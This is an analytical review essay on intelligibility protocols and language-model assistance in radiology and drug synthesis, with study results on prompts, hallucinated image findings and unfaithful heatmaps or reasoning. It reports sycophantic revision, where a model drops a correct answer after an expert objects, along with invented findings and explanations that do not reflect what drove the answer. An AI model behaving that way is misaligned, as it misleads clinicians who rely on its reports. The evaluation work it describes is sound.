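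MATCH is easy to define for a diagnosis, or for a number if the parties accept some tolerance, but AGREE is much harder. Software can check whether two explanations are equivalent if they are statements in formal logic. For explanations in ordinary language, Baskar and colleagues expect that deciding whether they agree may require a trained model. They also assume that the two parties are "compatible", meaning that they always give the same verdict on whether two predictions match and whether two explanations agree. This prevents a good deal of confusion. For example, if a model sends REVISE, a compatible radiologist can only ratify, because both judge that the model has adopted the radiologist's position.

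Two compatible parties could still refute each other forever. A version of the protocol, PXP(k), prevents this by allowing each kind of repeated reply, such as a REFUTE in answer to a REFUTE, at most k times before one party has to end the session.

### One X-ray session

Here is an invented session about a chest X-ray that shows a pleural effusion, which is fluid between the lung and the chest wall. The fluid has collected on the left and blurred the sharp corner where the diaphragm meets the ribs.

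The model first sends a message tagged INIT, with pleural effusion as its prediction and a blurred right corner as its explanation. The radiologist also sees an effusion, so the predictions match, but to them the left corner looks blurred and the right one sharp. They check the right side again, find no reason to change their view, and send REFUTE with their own diagnosis and reason.

The model now makes the same comparison and also finds that the predictions match but the explanations differ. It then runs LEARN, which for a language model can be as simple as adding the radiologist's message to the text it is working from. Its new answer is an effusion on the left, because the left corner is blurred. The prediction and explanation now both match the radiologist's, so the model tags its reply REVISE. The radiologist compares again, agrees with both and sends RATIFY. Either party can then close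 the session with a message tagged TERM.

Suppose the model's first message had been "There is no effusion because both corners are sharp." The radiologist would have understood this just as well and could have corrected it in a sentence. But neither the prediction nor the explanation would have matched the radiologist's, so the tag would have been REJECT.

### From tags to intelligibility

Baskar and colleagues define intelligibility by the tags each party sends. A session is one-way intelligible for the radiologist if the radiologist sent at least one RATIFY or REVISE and no REJECT. It is one-way intelligible for the model if the model's tags meet the same condition, and two-way intelligible if both parties' tags do. The effusion session is two-way intelligible because the radiologist sent REFUTE and then RATIFY, and the model sent REVISE.

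They adapt Michie's terms to describe a system over many sessions. A system is strongly intelligible for a human if every session is one-way intelligible for that human, and ultra-strongly intelligible if the human also sent at least one REVISE. *Multi-Turn Human–LLM Interaction Through the Lens of a Two-Way Intelligibility Protocol* (Mestha, Bania and colleagues, 2024, revised 2025) reports the first implementation with a language model. It applies the terms to single sessions and to either party. A session is strongly intelligible for a party if every substantive tag that party sent was RATIFY or REVISE, and ultra-strongly intelligible if at least one was REVISE. By this stricter test, the effusion session is ultra-strongly intelligible for the model but not strongly intelligible for the radiologist, who sent a REFUTE.

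Under the axioms, a radiologist who refutes an explanation has found it intelligible, but under these definitions, a session in which the radiologist refutes the model and then stops is not intelligible for the radiologist. Baskar and colleagues explain the difference using the example of someone reading a mathematical proof. If the reader answers with REFUTE, the tag alone can't show whether they found a mistake in the proof or couldn't follow it. The precaution is reasonable, but it means that an expert who catches the model in a plain error and moves on to the next case adds nothing to the count.

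A more serious problem is that the two parties can agree and still be wrong. To prove that their definitions fit the axioms, Baskar and colleagues must assume that a party's performance has improved whenever it changes its view to match the other's. Under that assumption, a radiologist who abandons a correct diagnosis for the model's wrong one has improved, just like one who corrects a mistake. Both would send REVISE, but RAIR and RSR distinguish them because they use the correct answer, which the tags leave out.

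In the protocol, either party can consult an "oracle", a source that is never wrong, such as a laboratory experiment. Baskar and colleagues prove that if one party has the oracle's answer and the two compatible parties reach a consensus, both end up with the right answer. They expect people to use the protocol when consulting the oracle is slow or expensive, as in medicinal chemistry. When nobody has consulted it, though, the proof gives no reason to think that a consensus is correct. Baskar and colleagues accept that the form of messages alone can reveal only so much about understanding.

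### Older systems described in the protocol's terms

Before anyone had connected a language model to PXP, Baskar and colleagues applied its tags to other people's existing systems. One was a program, described in 2020, that classified chest X-rays as Covid or not Covid. Neural networks estimated the probability of features such as an enlarged heart, and a decision tree used these estimates to classify the X-ray and produce a written explanation. In one case, the program answered "not Covid" and listed a low probability of air-space opacification, the whitening that appears when something other than air fills the lung. A senior radiologist replied that an opacity of this kind, in the right upper lobe, was missing from the explanation.

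The radiologist assessed 30 films. On 17, the program's prediction was correct and its explanation sufficient, which the authors count as RATIFY. They count another 11 as REFUTE and two as REJECT. The program's prediction was correct on 21 films, so on four its explanation was incomplete or incorrect even though its prediction was right. Measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed these four cases.

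The split between REFUTE and REJECT is less solid. On three of the films counted as REFUTE, the radiologist had marked the prediction as wrong and the explanation as incomplete, which seems to fit REJECT in the table of tags. The authors treated any insufficient explanation as refuted, whatever the radiologist thought of the prediction. This does not affect the 17 sessions that count as intelligible for the radiologist, but it shows how much the tags depend on the person who assigns them to real comments. The program had no way to respond to the radiologist, so two-way intelligibility was impossible.

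In an example from drug design, knowledge passed in the other direction, from human to machine. Researchers gave neural networks chemists' knowledge about ring structures and functional groups (the reactive parts of a molecule), written as logical statements, and measured how well the networks predicted molecules' properties on 73 datasets. The knowledge improved one type of network's predictions on 71 datasets and another type's on 63. Baskar and colleagues classify these as cases where the machine revised its model. The measured gain in performance is better evidence than a tag. But a chemist could not understand the resulting networks, so communication was again one-way.

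The most impressive example is PEIRS, a system described in 1993 for chemical pathology, where specialists interpret the results of tests on blood and similar samples. PEIRS showed a pathologist each conclusion with the rules that led to it. When the pathologist disagreed, they supplied a correction, and the system changed its rules to fit. Over roughly 120 working days, these corrections increased the number of rules from about 200 to 950. By then, its conclusions and reasons were both right about 92% of the time, and it interpreted around 500 reports a day. A commercial successor was still interpreting about 8,000 reports a day in 2022.

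PEIRS is good evidence that experts can improve a system by refuting its explanations, but it had two advantages over a language model. It displayed the rules it had used, so its explanations were faithful by design. Each correction also changed the system permanently, whereas a correction typed into a prompt affects a language model only while it remains in the model's input.

### The experiments with a language model

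Mestha and colleagues wrote a program in which the two parties communicate only through a scheduler. According to *Beyond Message Passing* (2026), a survey of communication protocols for AI agents, the scheduler calls on one party, stores its message in a shared database, and passes the message to the other party as context for the reply. The commands in the project's code repository, karannb's *interact*, set a limit of five rounds.

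The model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which its developer, Anthropic, has since replaced. In the radiology experiment, it diagnosed 20 X-ray cases covering five diseases. No radiologist was available, so the researchers used a database containing the diagnosis and explanation for each case from Radiopaedia, an online reference work for radiologists. They ran the experiment five times.

In the chemistry experiment, the model worked on the synthesis of 20 molecules from DrugBank, a public database of drugs. One of the paper's authors, a chemist, responded to its proposals, and two other chemists later did the same.

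| Sessions out of 20 | X-rays, database | Chemist who was an author | Second chemist | Third chemist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way intelligible | 19 | 18 | 19 | 17 |
| Ultra-strong for the human | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ultra-strong for the model | 15 | 10 | 8 | 11 |

With only 20 sessions in each column, the differences in the top row mean very little. The 95% confidence interval is about 64% to 95% for 17 out of 20 and about 76% to 99% for 19 out of 20.

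### How much agreement the counts required

A session can qualify for the first row with very little conversation, so the row is weaker evidence of mutual understanding than it looks. If the model's first answer satisfies the chemist, the chemist sends RATIFY and the model can reply with RATIFY. Each party has then sent one approving tag and no REJECT, so the session is two-way intelligible. Many of the sessions went like this, with the human ratifying at once. The model did well in those sessions, but they don't show how it responds to an objection.

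The table gives a minimum for the number of two-way intelligible sessions in which the model either never revised its answer or refuted the expert at some point. For the second chemist, 19 sessions were two-way intelligible and only 8 were ultra-strong for the model, so there were at least 11 such sessions. The same subtraction gives at least 4 for the X-rays, 8 for the chemist who was an author and 6 for the third chemist.

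Mestha and colleagues also used a second language model to decide whether two explanations agreed, and in the X-ray experiment no human was present to overrule it. If the second model's standard for agreement is too loose, it will count vague explanations as equivalent to Radiopaedia's, and the number of RATIFY tags will rise. If the standard is too strict, it will count differences in wording as disagreements, and the first model will appear to revise its view when it has only rephrased it. Radiologists would need to judge a sample of the same pairs of explanations to find out which happens. The circuit experiment by Ai and colleagues tested whether explanations teach people anything, which is a slightly different question, but its results are also a reason to do this check.

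A mistaken judge could also produce the pattern that Baskar and colleagues call a "lucky machine", in which the machine's diagnosis happens to be right but its explanation is gibberish. The human refutes the explanation, the machine sends REVISE with more gibberish, and this repeats until one of them gives up. Under the definitions, the session is intelligible for the machine because it keeps sending REVISE. This exchange could not happen between two compatible parties, but it could happen if the machine wrongly judges that it has adopted the human's view.

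### Why the human never scored

The zero for the X-rays follows from the experiment's design, so it doesn't show whether the model could teach anyone anything. The human side was a fixed database entry, and the *interact* repository describes the radiology task as a special case in which the human side can never revise. The result would have been zero however good the model was.

The chemists could change their minds, but the measure would have missed many of the times they did. A session is ultra-strong for the chemist only if the chemist sent at least one REVISE and never sent REFUTE. A session in which the chemist disputed a route and was then persuaded by the model's reply would not count, though this is probably what most people think of as learning from an argument.

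If the two parties are compatible, no session can be ultra-strong for both. The model can send REVISE only after the human has sent REFUTE, because a RATIFY leaves nothing to revise and a REJECT stops the model from learning. Every session that was ultra-strong for the model must therefore contain a human refutation, which prevents it from being ultra-strong for the human. This rules out 10 of the first chemist's 20 sessions, 8 of the second's and 11 of the third's, whatever the chemists learned. Real chemists and a language model may not be perfectly compatible, but the more sessions count in the model's row, the fewer can clearly count in the human's.

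Better evidence would be easy to collect. The chemists could write down a route before seeing the model's and again afterwards, as in the answer-then-revise design. Any change would be visible regardless of which tags they had sent.

### What the model's revisions measure

The last row counts sessions in which the model took up the expert's correction. In 44 of the 80 sessions in the table, the model sent at least one REVISE and never sent REFUTE, so it did not hold out against any objection in those sessions.

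Whether that is good depends on whether the objections were right. With the X-rays they presumably were, because the database supplied the reference diagnosis, but a chemist's objection may be wrong. If a chemist wrongly disputed a sound synthesis route and the model accepted the objection, the session would count as ultra-strong for the model. If the model defended the route and eventually persuaded the chemist, the session would not count for either of them. Sycophancy, where a model gives up a right answer because the user disagrees, would therefore also produce REVISE tags.

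Researchers could separate the two explanations by putting deliberate mistakes into the database. A model that uses the content of an objection should revise less often when the objection contradicts what is visible on the film. If a model revises equally often after right and wrong objections, its REVISE tags show only that it is compliant.

Mestha and colleagues also report that the model's performance improved through the interaction. The sample prompt in the first version of their paper includes the reference explanation, so if the model then gives a matching explanation for the same film, it has repeated what it was told. A higher score on films that the two parties have already discussed therefore measures whether the model can take in feedback. To show that the model had become better at reading X-rays, its score would have to rise on films that nobody had discussed with it. The code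 keeps separate training, validation and test data, so the researchers had the means to test this.

The validation data matter for another reason. In the theory, a machine that revises its view is supposed to be better for it. The program can enforce this by checking a proposed update against validation cases, but the repository's command for live sessions with a chemist turns this learning check off. Without it, the model could accept a chemist's correction, send REVISE and be no better at planning the next synthesis. (The same command names Claude 3 Sonnet, an older model than the one used for the simulated sessions, so anyone repeating the work should check which model produced which results.)

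### What the authors claim

Mestha and colleagues describe the experiments with people as "uncontrolled" and present the work as a first step. They conclude that the protocol can capture one-way and two-way intelligibility in conversations with a language model, and that two-way intelligibility is useful for designing systems that people and machines use together.

The results support the first conclusion if "capture" means that the program can run a conversation under these rules and record it in a form that software can count. It did so with a database and with three chemists, on two quite different tasks. Such a record is useful in itself because ordinary chat logs are hard to analyse. A researcher could count the tags to get a first estimate of how often a model changes its answer after an objection.

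The second conclusion has much less support. The study had no comparison group of chemists using the same model in an ordinary chat, so nobody can say whether the tags improved the routes. One of the three chemists was an author of the paper and so knew the hoped-for result, although the other two produced similar counts. A chemist's RATIFY also does not establish that a synthesis would work.

Later surveys have not always described these results as carefully as the original paper did. *A Survey of AI Agent Protocols* (2025) treats the experiments as empirical support for the protocol's potential, which is close to the original claim. But *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (2025) states that the protocol's effectiveness "has been verified" in radiology and drug discovery, although no radiologist took part in the radiology experiment.

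## What the radiologist tells the model

A text-only model works from the radiologist's description of the scan, so its answer depends on what the radiologist noticed, chose to mention and put into the right words.

### A model against internet search

In the Munich study of brain scans, Kim and colleagues compared a language model with ordinary internet search. The six residents had two to eleven months' experience reading brain MRI. They used GPT-4 through Perplexity, a search engine that retrieves web pages and has a language model write an answer citing them. They could still search the internet to check the model's suggestions, so the study measured what a model adds to search.

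The residents included the right diagnosis among their three in 70 of 114 readings (61.4%) with the model, compared with 53 of 114 (46.5%) with search alone (p = 0.033). An analysis that allowed for differences between readers and between scans gave a similar result (p = 0.021). The size of the gain is less certain, since a simple 95% interval runs from about 2 to 28 percentage points. In both conditions, residents took just over seven minutes per scan and their median confidence was 3 out of 5.

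Kim and colleagues deliberately selected hard cases by choosing uncommon conditions and excluding nine readings in which the resident already knew the answer with confidence.

### Where the right diagnosis got lost

The researchers had chat logs for 113 of the readings with the model. The model named the right diagnosis in 73 of them, and the residents submitted it in 60 of those and missed it in 13. In the other 40, the model never named the right diagnosis, though residents found it by themselves in 10. So in 30 of the 43 readings that ended with a wrong answer, the model had never suggested the right one.

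Poor descriptions explain some of these failures. Three radiologists reviewed the logs and found inaccurate information in the residents' prompts in 9.2% of cases. That is about ten readings, so even if every one misled the model, they would account for only a quarter of the 40 failures. But the 9.2% does not include omissions, which may well be more common than errors. Some failures must also reflect the limits of GPT-4, or diseases that look much the same on scans.

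The model made false statements in 11.5% of cases. Nine of the 13 false statements misdescribed how a disease looks on a scan, and the other four linked a disease to the wrong part of the anatomy. Residents chose between suggestions largely by comparing the scan with the expected appearance of each disease, so such mistakes could make them reject the right one. The average response cited 13 sources, too many to check in seven minutes.

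The length of the model's lists helps explain the 13 missed suggestions. The model named an average of 7.6 possible diagnoses per case, and residents could submit only three. They usually narrowed the list by looking for sample images, which the model was bad at finding. One resident asked for images of a viral brain infection and got pictures of the prime minister of India. Radiopaedia worked better for finding images.

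Residents sent an average of 2.1 queries per case. They asked for possible diagnoses in almost two-thirds of them and asked what a suspected disease looks like in only 3.7%. The exchanges included little of the questioning and objecting that might have exposed a bad description, so the first prompt mattered a great deal.

### How a description misleads

Some descriptions were wrong. One resident described a cavernous malformation, a tangle of small abnormal blood vessels, as "extra-axial", or outside the brain tissue. A model that relies on this description will consider diseases of the brain's coverings, which don't include the correct diagnosis. Another resident asked about shrinkage of the whole brain when only the head of the caudate nucleus, a structure deep in the brain, had shrunk. Shrinkage there is a classic sign of Huntington's disease, whereas shrinkage of the whole brain has many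 causes, including old age.

Leaving something out can do as much damage. A resident did not give the age of a patient with spinocerebellar ataxia, an inherited disease of movement and balance, and the model suggested diagnoses such as atypical forms of Parkinson's disease.

Too much history can also mislead the model. Kim and colleagues describe a patient with posterior reversible encephalopathy syndrome (PRES), a swelling of the brain that usually resolves with treatment. The prompt mentioned the patient's kidney transplant, which they class as irrelevant information that biased the answer. Calling the transplant irrelevant is debatable, because drugs that prevent transplant rejection are a known cause of PRES. The example shows how hard it is to decide which parts of the history matter before knowing the diagnosis.

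Leaving out the history can also be risky. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation from brain MRI*, tested models on the written findings from 4,293 reports. DeepSeek-R1, the best of ten models, got every diagnosis right for 72.0% of patients when given the findings as free text, and for 87.1% when given them in a structured format with clinical information added. The improvement reflects both changes combined, neither of which required anyone to look at the scan again.

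In the most instructive error in the Munich logs, the model's suggestions leaned heavily towards multiple sclerosis after a resident accurately described a lesion as "juxtacortical", which means next to the cortex, the brain's outer layer. The patient had a multinodular and vacuolating neuronal tumour, a harmless growth that looks like a cluster of tiny bubbles and usually sits just beneath the cortex. Multiple sclerosis also causes lesions there, and "juxtacortical" is a standard term in its diagnostic criteria, so a model trained on medical text will have processed the word very often in discussions of that disease.

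The location is something the two diseases share, so it cannot distinguish them. The bubbly appearance can, and when a prompt about this kind of tumour left it out, the suggestions were highly unspecific. A better prompt would have described a cluster of small, bubble-like nodules just beneath the cortex. But to write that, the resident has to realise that the bubbles matter, which is much of the skill they are consulting the model to make up for. (The researchers noticed the effect of "juxtacortical" while observing the sessions. They did not rerun the prompt with only that word changed, so how much it contributed is uncertain.)

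### A ten-minute tutorial

Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting LLM-assisted diagnosis*, tested whether residents could learn to write better prompts. Nine residents who had not taken part in the earlier study each read thirty brain scans in three sessions of ten. They used internet search in the first session, Perplexity running GPT-4 Turbo in the second, and the same tool after a tutorial in the third.

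The tutorial lasted no more than ten minutes. It taught residents that a detailed description of the finding matters most, including its location, shape, size and contrast enhancement (whether it brightens after an injection of dye). According to the tutorial, a wrong location is especially harmful, and uploading screenshots helps only slightly. Residents were also advised to include only the history relevant to the finding and to avoid loaded terms such as "juxtacortical". They received a template that instructed the model to act as a senior neuroradiologist and return a table of the three most likely diagnoses, each with an explanation.

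| | Internet search | Model, no tutorial | Model after tutorial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Right diagnosis in top three | 32.2% (28 of 87) | 44.8% (39 of 87) | 62.5% (55 of 88) |
| Confidence rated 4 or 5 out of 5 | 18% | 31% | 54% |
| Average time per scan | 7 min 43 s | 8 min 59 s | 8 min 35 s |

The gain after the tutorial was 17.7 percentage points (p = 0.042 after correction for multiple comparisons), with a simple 95% interval of roughly 3 to 32.

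Without the tutorial, the model's advantage over internet search was not statistically significant (p = 0.119). Kim and colleagues suggest that residents in the earlier study did better because they had received a short introduction with a sample prompt. That may be true, but the advantage was similar in both studies, at 12.6 points in the tutorial study and 14.9 in the earlier one. The tutorial study also had fewer readings in each condition, which makes a similar advantage less likely to reach significance.

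A more serious problem is that every resident did the sessions in the same order. The researchers rotated the sets of scans, so each set appeared equally often in each condition and the last session did not have easier cases. But by the third session, the residents had already worked through twenty difficult brain scans and used Perplexity on ten of them. Their ordinary training may also have helped, since the sessions ran from March to May 2024 and the residents started with an average of about two months' experience in neuroradiology. No group did a second session with the model but without the tutorial, so the study cannot separate the tutorial's effect from practice.

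The tutorial almost certainly changed how the residents wrote. Full instructions rose from 35.2% of queries to 95.4%, and the keyword searches that had made up the rest nearly disappeared. Practice alone is unlikely to have caused such a sudden change. It is less clear whether the new prompts contained better descriptions, because the reported rate of incorrect descriptions, 5.8% of queries, covers both sessions with the model. The template may also have helped by asking for exactly three ranked diagnoses, the number residents had to submit, so a resident could copy the model's list instead of choosing from a longer one.

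The choice of scans may also have favoured the tutorial. The researchers based its advice on two earlier studies. One had used all thirty of these scans, and the other had used twenty of them. Advice drawn from mistakes on particular scans may work better on those scans than on new ones.

A hospital could reasonably give its residents such a tutorial anyway, since it takes ten minutes and the advice is sensible, but it should not count on a gain of 17.7 points. Some residents still struggled to describe the images because they didn't know enough about brain anatomy or the types of MRI image, and a prompt template can't supply that knowledge.

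### The same scan in different words

A third Munich study shows the effect of the description more directly. As AuntMinnie reports, Severin Schramm and colleagues (2026) had twelve doctors describe the same forty brain scans. Four were neuroradiologists, four were radiology residents, and four were neurology or neurosurgery residents with no formal training in radiology. The researchers gave each description to GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. Each doctor first named up to three diagnoses alone, then revised them after seeing GPT-4.1's suggestions.

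| Who described the scan | Doctor alone | Three models, from the doctor's description | Doctor after seeing GPT-4.1's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurology and neurosurgery residents | 43.2% | 63.2–67.1% | 62.6% |
| Radiology residents | 59.6% | 71.8–77.6% | 74.4% |
| Neuroradiologists | 83.1% | 78.8–83.8% | 87.5% |

Every row used the same models and scans, so the roughly 16-point difference between the top and bottom of the middle column comes from the descriptions. Independent experts rated the neuroradiologists' descriptions the most correct and complete. *LLM Support in Brain MRI Shows an Expertise Paradox*, a summary of the same study, reports that the radiology residents' descriptions were highly correct but only moderately complete. This supports the suspicion that the 9.2% error rate in the first Munich study missed much of the problem because it didn't count omissions.

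All three models did much better from the residents' descriptions than the residents did themselves. Even when their descriptions were poor, the residents had often seen enough to support the right diagnosis but did not know which disease the findings indicated, and the model could supply that knowledge. The neuroradiologists mostly had the knowledge already, and their gain of 4.4 points could be due to chance (p = 0.086).

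Song and colleagues (2026, *American Journal of Roentgenology*) found a similar pattern in chest imaging. Five thoracic radiologists and five residents read 93 complex CT, MRI and PET/CT cases. Each reader chose a diagnosis and described the key findings in free text (OC Academy, *Can AI Outperform Human Radiologists in Diagnostic Reasoning?*, 2026). Gemini 3.0 Pro then ranked five possible diagnoses from the text alone. It was right 67.3% of the time with the radiologists' descriptions and 60.4% with the residents'.

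Omnicuris, a medical education site, reports that the residents' own accuracy rose from 56.8% to 65.2% when they saw the model's output, while the radiologists' accuracy did not change significantly. The assisted residents therefore did better than they had alone and better than the model working from their descriptions, which would be complementary performance if the model's score counts only its first choice. Such a result is plausible because a resident can compare the model's suggestions with the scan and notice when one doesn't fit.

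The gap between the two groups' descriptions was about 7 points in the chest study and 16 in the brain study. The brain study's lowest group had no radiology training, which probably accounts for much of the difference. The gap between neuroradiologists and radiology residents was only about 6 or 7 points.

### What the model cannot correct

If the radiologist reports the wrong location for a lesion, a text-only model will base its explanation on that location. The explanation may then seem to confirm the mistake, because it shows how well a particular disease fits the description.

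A good conversation could recover some details that the radiologist left out. For example, a question from the model about whether the lesion looks bubbly might send the resident back to the scan. The conversation is much less likely to reveal a lesion that the radiologist never noticed, because nothing in the description points to it.

The first two Munich studies could not measure how much this matters, because arrows marked the abnormalities. In the first, Kim and colleagues also excluded two readings in which the resident could not recognise the finding despite the arrow. The tutorial study acknowledges that residents might have missed some of the subtler findings in practice. The gains in these studies apply only to the work that comes after detection, although missed findings cause most errors in radiology.

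Some experiments make a model look less dependent on radiologists than it is. In *Impact of Large Language Model Assistance on Radiologists' Diagnostic Performance*, a study of 127 brain tumours, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet received selected images and structured radiology reports. The human readers saw selected images and basic demographic details, but not the reports. Claude included the right diagnosis among its three suggested diagnoses in 85.0% of cases, compared with 62.5% for trainees. A trainee who improves after seeing such an answer may be benefiting from the report writer's observations, but in ordinary use the trainee would have to write the description.

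### Models that look at the scan

Vision-language models could remove this limit, though on difficult cases they may still do better with a description. Song and colleagues also gave Gemini 3.0 Pro the chest images directly, and it was 52.7% accurate, compared with 63.9% when it was given the readers' descriptions. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes an August 2026 study that found a much larger gap, but that study used a stronger model for text than for images.

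Models have improved at reading selected images. *AI achieves board-level performance on the Japan diagnostic radiology board examination* reports that Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, answered 85.3% of 327 image-based questions correctly with the images and 74.3% without them. GPT-5.1, released the same month, did not benefit from the images. An exam presents a few chosen images, but a radiologist may have to search hundreds of slices for a finding nobody has pointed out.

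Some newer systems take the whole scan as input. Imaging Technology News' *New AI Model for Chest CT Exams Now Available from HOPPR* (2026) announces one that describes the lungs, heart, bones and other regions from a three-dimensional chest CT. In an interview for Diagnostic Imaging's *Generative AI in Radiology* (2026), the radiologist Nina Kottler discusses research in which AI-drafted CT and X-ray reports improved detection. An announcement and an interview are weak evidence of how often such systems catch what a radiologist would have missed. Syfrah's registry entry *Evaluating a Text-Prompt AI Assistant for Chest CT Scans (AI-REPORT Study)* (2026) describes a more rigorous test, a randomised crossover trial involving Zhongshan Hospital in Shanghai and estimated to start in June 2026.

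A model that reads the scan itself could be less accurate on average than a text-only model and still be more useful for catching a radiologist's mistakes, because its errors don't necessarily follow from the radiologist's. Average accuracy therefore can't show which model is the better partner. Researchers could test this by comparing the answers a model gives from the scan with those it gives from the radiologist's description, in cases where the radiologist missed or misdescribed the abnormality.

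## Whether the model's stated reasons in imaging can be relied on

A vision-language model can catch what a radiologist missed only if its reasons come from the scan. It also has to keep a correct answer when the radiologist wrongly objects to those reasons. Researchers have tested for both, mostly with small, openly available models, because several of the tests require access to a model's internal workings.

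### Asking about an image that isn't there

The simplest way to test whether a model's stated reasons come from the image is to ask about an image without supplying one. If the model describes findings anyway, it has made them up. A researcher can also supply the image but cover the abnormality, blur the whole picture or swap in another patient's scan. If the answer and the reasons stay the same, they probably didn't depend on the evidence that was removed.

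In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and other leading models of the time with questions about images that were not provided. The questions covered 20 subjects, including medicine. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time without mentioning that the image was missing. With extra instructions of the kind that benchmark tests often use, most models did so 90–100% of the time.

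The invented findings tended towards disease. The researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose a non-existent chest X-ray, brain MRI, heart tracing, pathology slide and skin photograph, 200 times each. Many replies were "normal" or gave no diagnosis, but more named a disease. These diseases included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. In a hospital, a failed upload could therefore produce a detailed and alarming report.

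Like the model that Lotfinia and colleagues tested, leading models can score well without images. On six widely used benchmarks, four leading models kept an average of 70–80% of their accuracy when Asadi and colleagues removed the images. The researchers then trained a small text-only model on the questions from a chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat the leading models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. Some of the explanations it wrote were indistinguishable from the reference explanations. So neither a high benchmark score nor a convincing explanation shows that a model used the image.

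These results don't prove that a model ignores an image when it has one, since the question alone may point to the same answer. *Mirage Probes* (2026) notes that researchers can only infer this failure by comparing the model's answers with and without the image. Changing part of the image gives better evidence of whether the model uses it.

### Hiding, blurring and reordering X-rays

Sharma, Long and colleagues (2026), in *CheXthought*, collected 103,592 step-by-step readings of chest X-rays from 501 radiologists and trainees in 71 countries. The readers spoke their reasoning aloud while using a cursor to trace where they were looking. The researchers trained one model, CheXthought-VLM, on both the reasoning and the tracings, and another, CheXthought-CoT, on the reasoning alone. They compared both with two openly available models, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking and MedGemma 1.5.

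In the first of four tests, each model was asked to interpret "this CXR" but was given no X-ray. Every model reported findings every time. The second test measured how often the models still reported an abnormality after the region containing it was blacked out. The third checked whether they mentioned poor image quality when the films were blurred or their resolution was lowered. In the last test, two of the models were shown a series of films from the same patient in the correct order, reversed or shuffled, to check whether they described the disease's course correctly.

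| Test (all figures are percentages) | CheXthought-VLM | CheXthought-CoT | Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | MedGemma 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported findings with no image | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Still reported the finding with its region hidden | 4 | 6 | 19.6 | 47.4 |
| Mentioned poor quality, blurred films | 100 | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| Mentioned poor quality, low-resolution films | 90 | 30 | 62 | 12 |
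| Correct course of disease, films in order | 95 | – | – | 59 |
| Correct course of disease, films reversed | 87 | – | – | 24 |
| Correct course of disease, films shuffled | 80 | – | – | 43 |

CheXthought-VLM invented findings whenever it had no film, yet it almost always dropped a finding when the region showing it was removed from the image. A model can therefore invent findings without an image and still use images when it has them. MedGemma 1.5 did much worse, with its accuracy on the course of disease falling from 59% to 24% when the films were in reverse order. This suggests that it often assumed a sequence of events instead of comparing the films.

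A low rate of reporting a finding after its region is hidden is reassuring only if the model reports the finding when the region is visible. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking classified only 4.3% of abnormal films correctly on two other collections, so its 19.6% rate is weak evidence that it looks in the right place. A model may also have good reason to keep reporting a finding, because a large pneumothorax can push the heart sideways and leave a clue outside the hidden region. MedGemma's rates for individual diseases are nearly all multiples of one-seventh, so each may rest on as few as seven films. The overall gap between 4% and 47.4% is too large for these problems to explain, but the figures for single diseases are unreliable.

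### Heatmaps as explanations

Some systems display a heatmap alongside the model's answer. In a vision-language model, the heatmap usually shows attention, the internal weights that set how much each part of the input contributes at a given step. If a model reports an enlarged heart and the heatmap highlights the heart, a radiologist will naturally take this as confirmation.

Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, tested whether the glowing regions are the ones that influence the model's answer. They divided each chest X-ray into a grid of 256 squares, covered one square at a time with grey, and recorded how much the model's preference for its answer changed. This gave them a second map, showing how much each square influenced the answer. They then calculated the rank correlation between the two maps, which is 1 if they order the squares identically, 0 if they are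 unrelated and −1 if they order them in reverse.

An attention heatmap is faithful only if the model uses the image and attends to the regions that influence its answer. No vision-language model in the audit met both conditions. The correlation between attention and influence ranged from −0.17 to −0.05 for three versions of MedGemma-4B, and was −0.12 for Qwen3-VL-8B on a coarser grid. LLaVA-RAD, which was trained on radiology images, had a positive correlation of 0.14. But it gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time, so the image had almost no influence for its heatmap to reflect.

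On a second collection of X-rays, MedGemma's correlations were slightly positive, at 0.05 to 0.06. The safest interpretation is that these heatmaps have almost no relation to what drives the answer, not that they consistently highlight the wrong areas.

The researchers also tested two older image classifiers, whose heatmaps matched the abnormalities radiologists had outlined better than chance on every measure. They argue that the problem therefore lies in the vision-language models' heatmaps and not in the test. This comparison is not decisive, because one classifier's heatmap peaked inside the radiologists' outline on 37.5% of films, and the best MedGemma heatmaps did so at least as often. The correlations between the two maps are the stronger evidence.

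A model's answer may still have come from the right part of the film even if its heatmap is misleading. Sadanandan and Behzadan could not extract a heatmap from CheXagent, a model specialized for chest X-rays, so they covered the region radiologists had outlined and compared the effect with covering a random region of the same size. Covering the outlined region affected the model's answer far more on one collection of films, but there was no clear difference on another, so a hospital would need to repeat such a test on its own films.

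Sharma and colleagues found a similar mismatch between a model's heatmaps and its statements. Training on the radiologists' tracings improved the model's statements about where abnormalities were, but its heatmaps matched the tracings no better than before, with the average correlation falling from 0.083 to −0.004.

### Whether the written reasoning drives the answer

*Position, Not Provenance* describes a test of whether the answers LLaVA-Med and MedGemma-4B give follow from their written reasoning, using 1,000 questions about radiology images for each model.

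The researchers first recorded each model's reasoning and answer. They then had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, change a single clinical detail in the reasoning, such as the size or side of a lesion, so that the reasoning implied a different answer. For example, an enlarged heart might be changed to a normal one. Finally, they replaced the original reasoning with the edited version and checked whether the model's answer changed to match.

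They inserted the text in two ways. In the first, they labelled it as evidence and told the model to trust it, so a changed answer could reflect either the content or the instruction. In the second, they placed the text where the model's own reasoning would normally go, so the model continued from it as if it had just written it and had no outside speaker to defer to.

| Answers that followed the edit | LLaVA-Med | MedGemma-4B |
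|---|---|---|
| Text presented as evidence | 33.3% | 55.9% |
| Text in place of the model's own reasoning | 73.5% | 61.6% |

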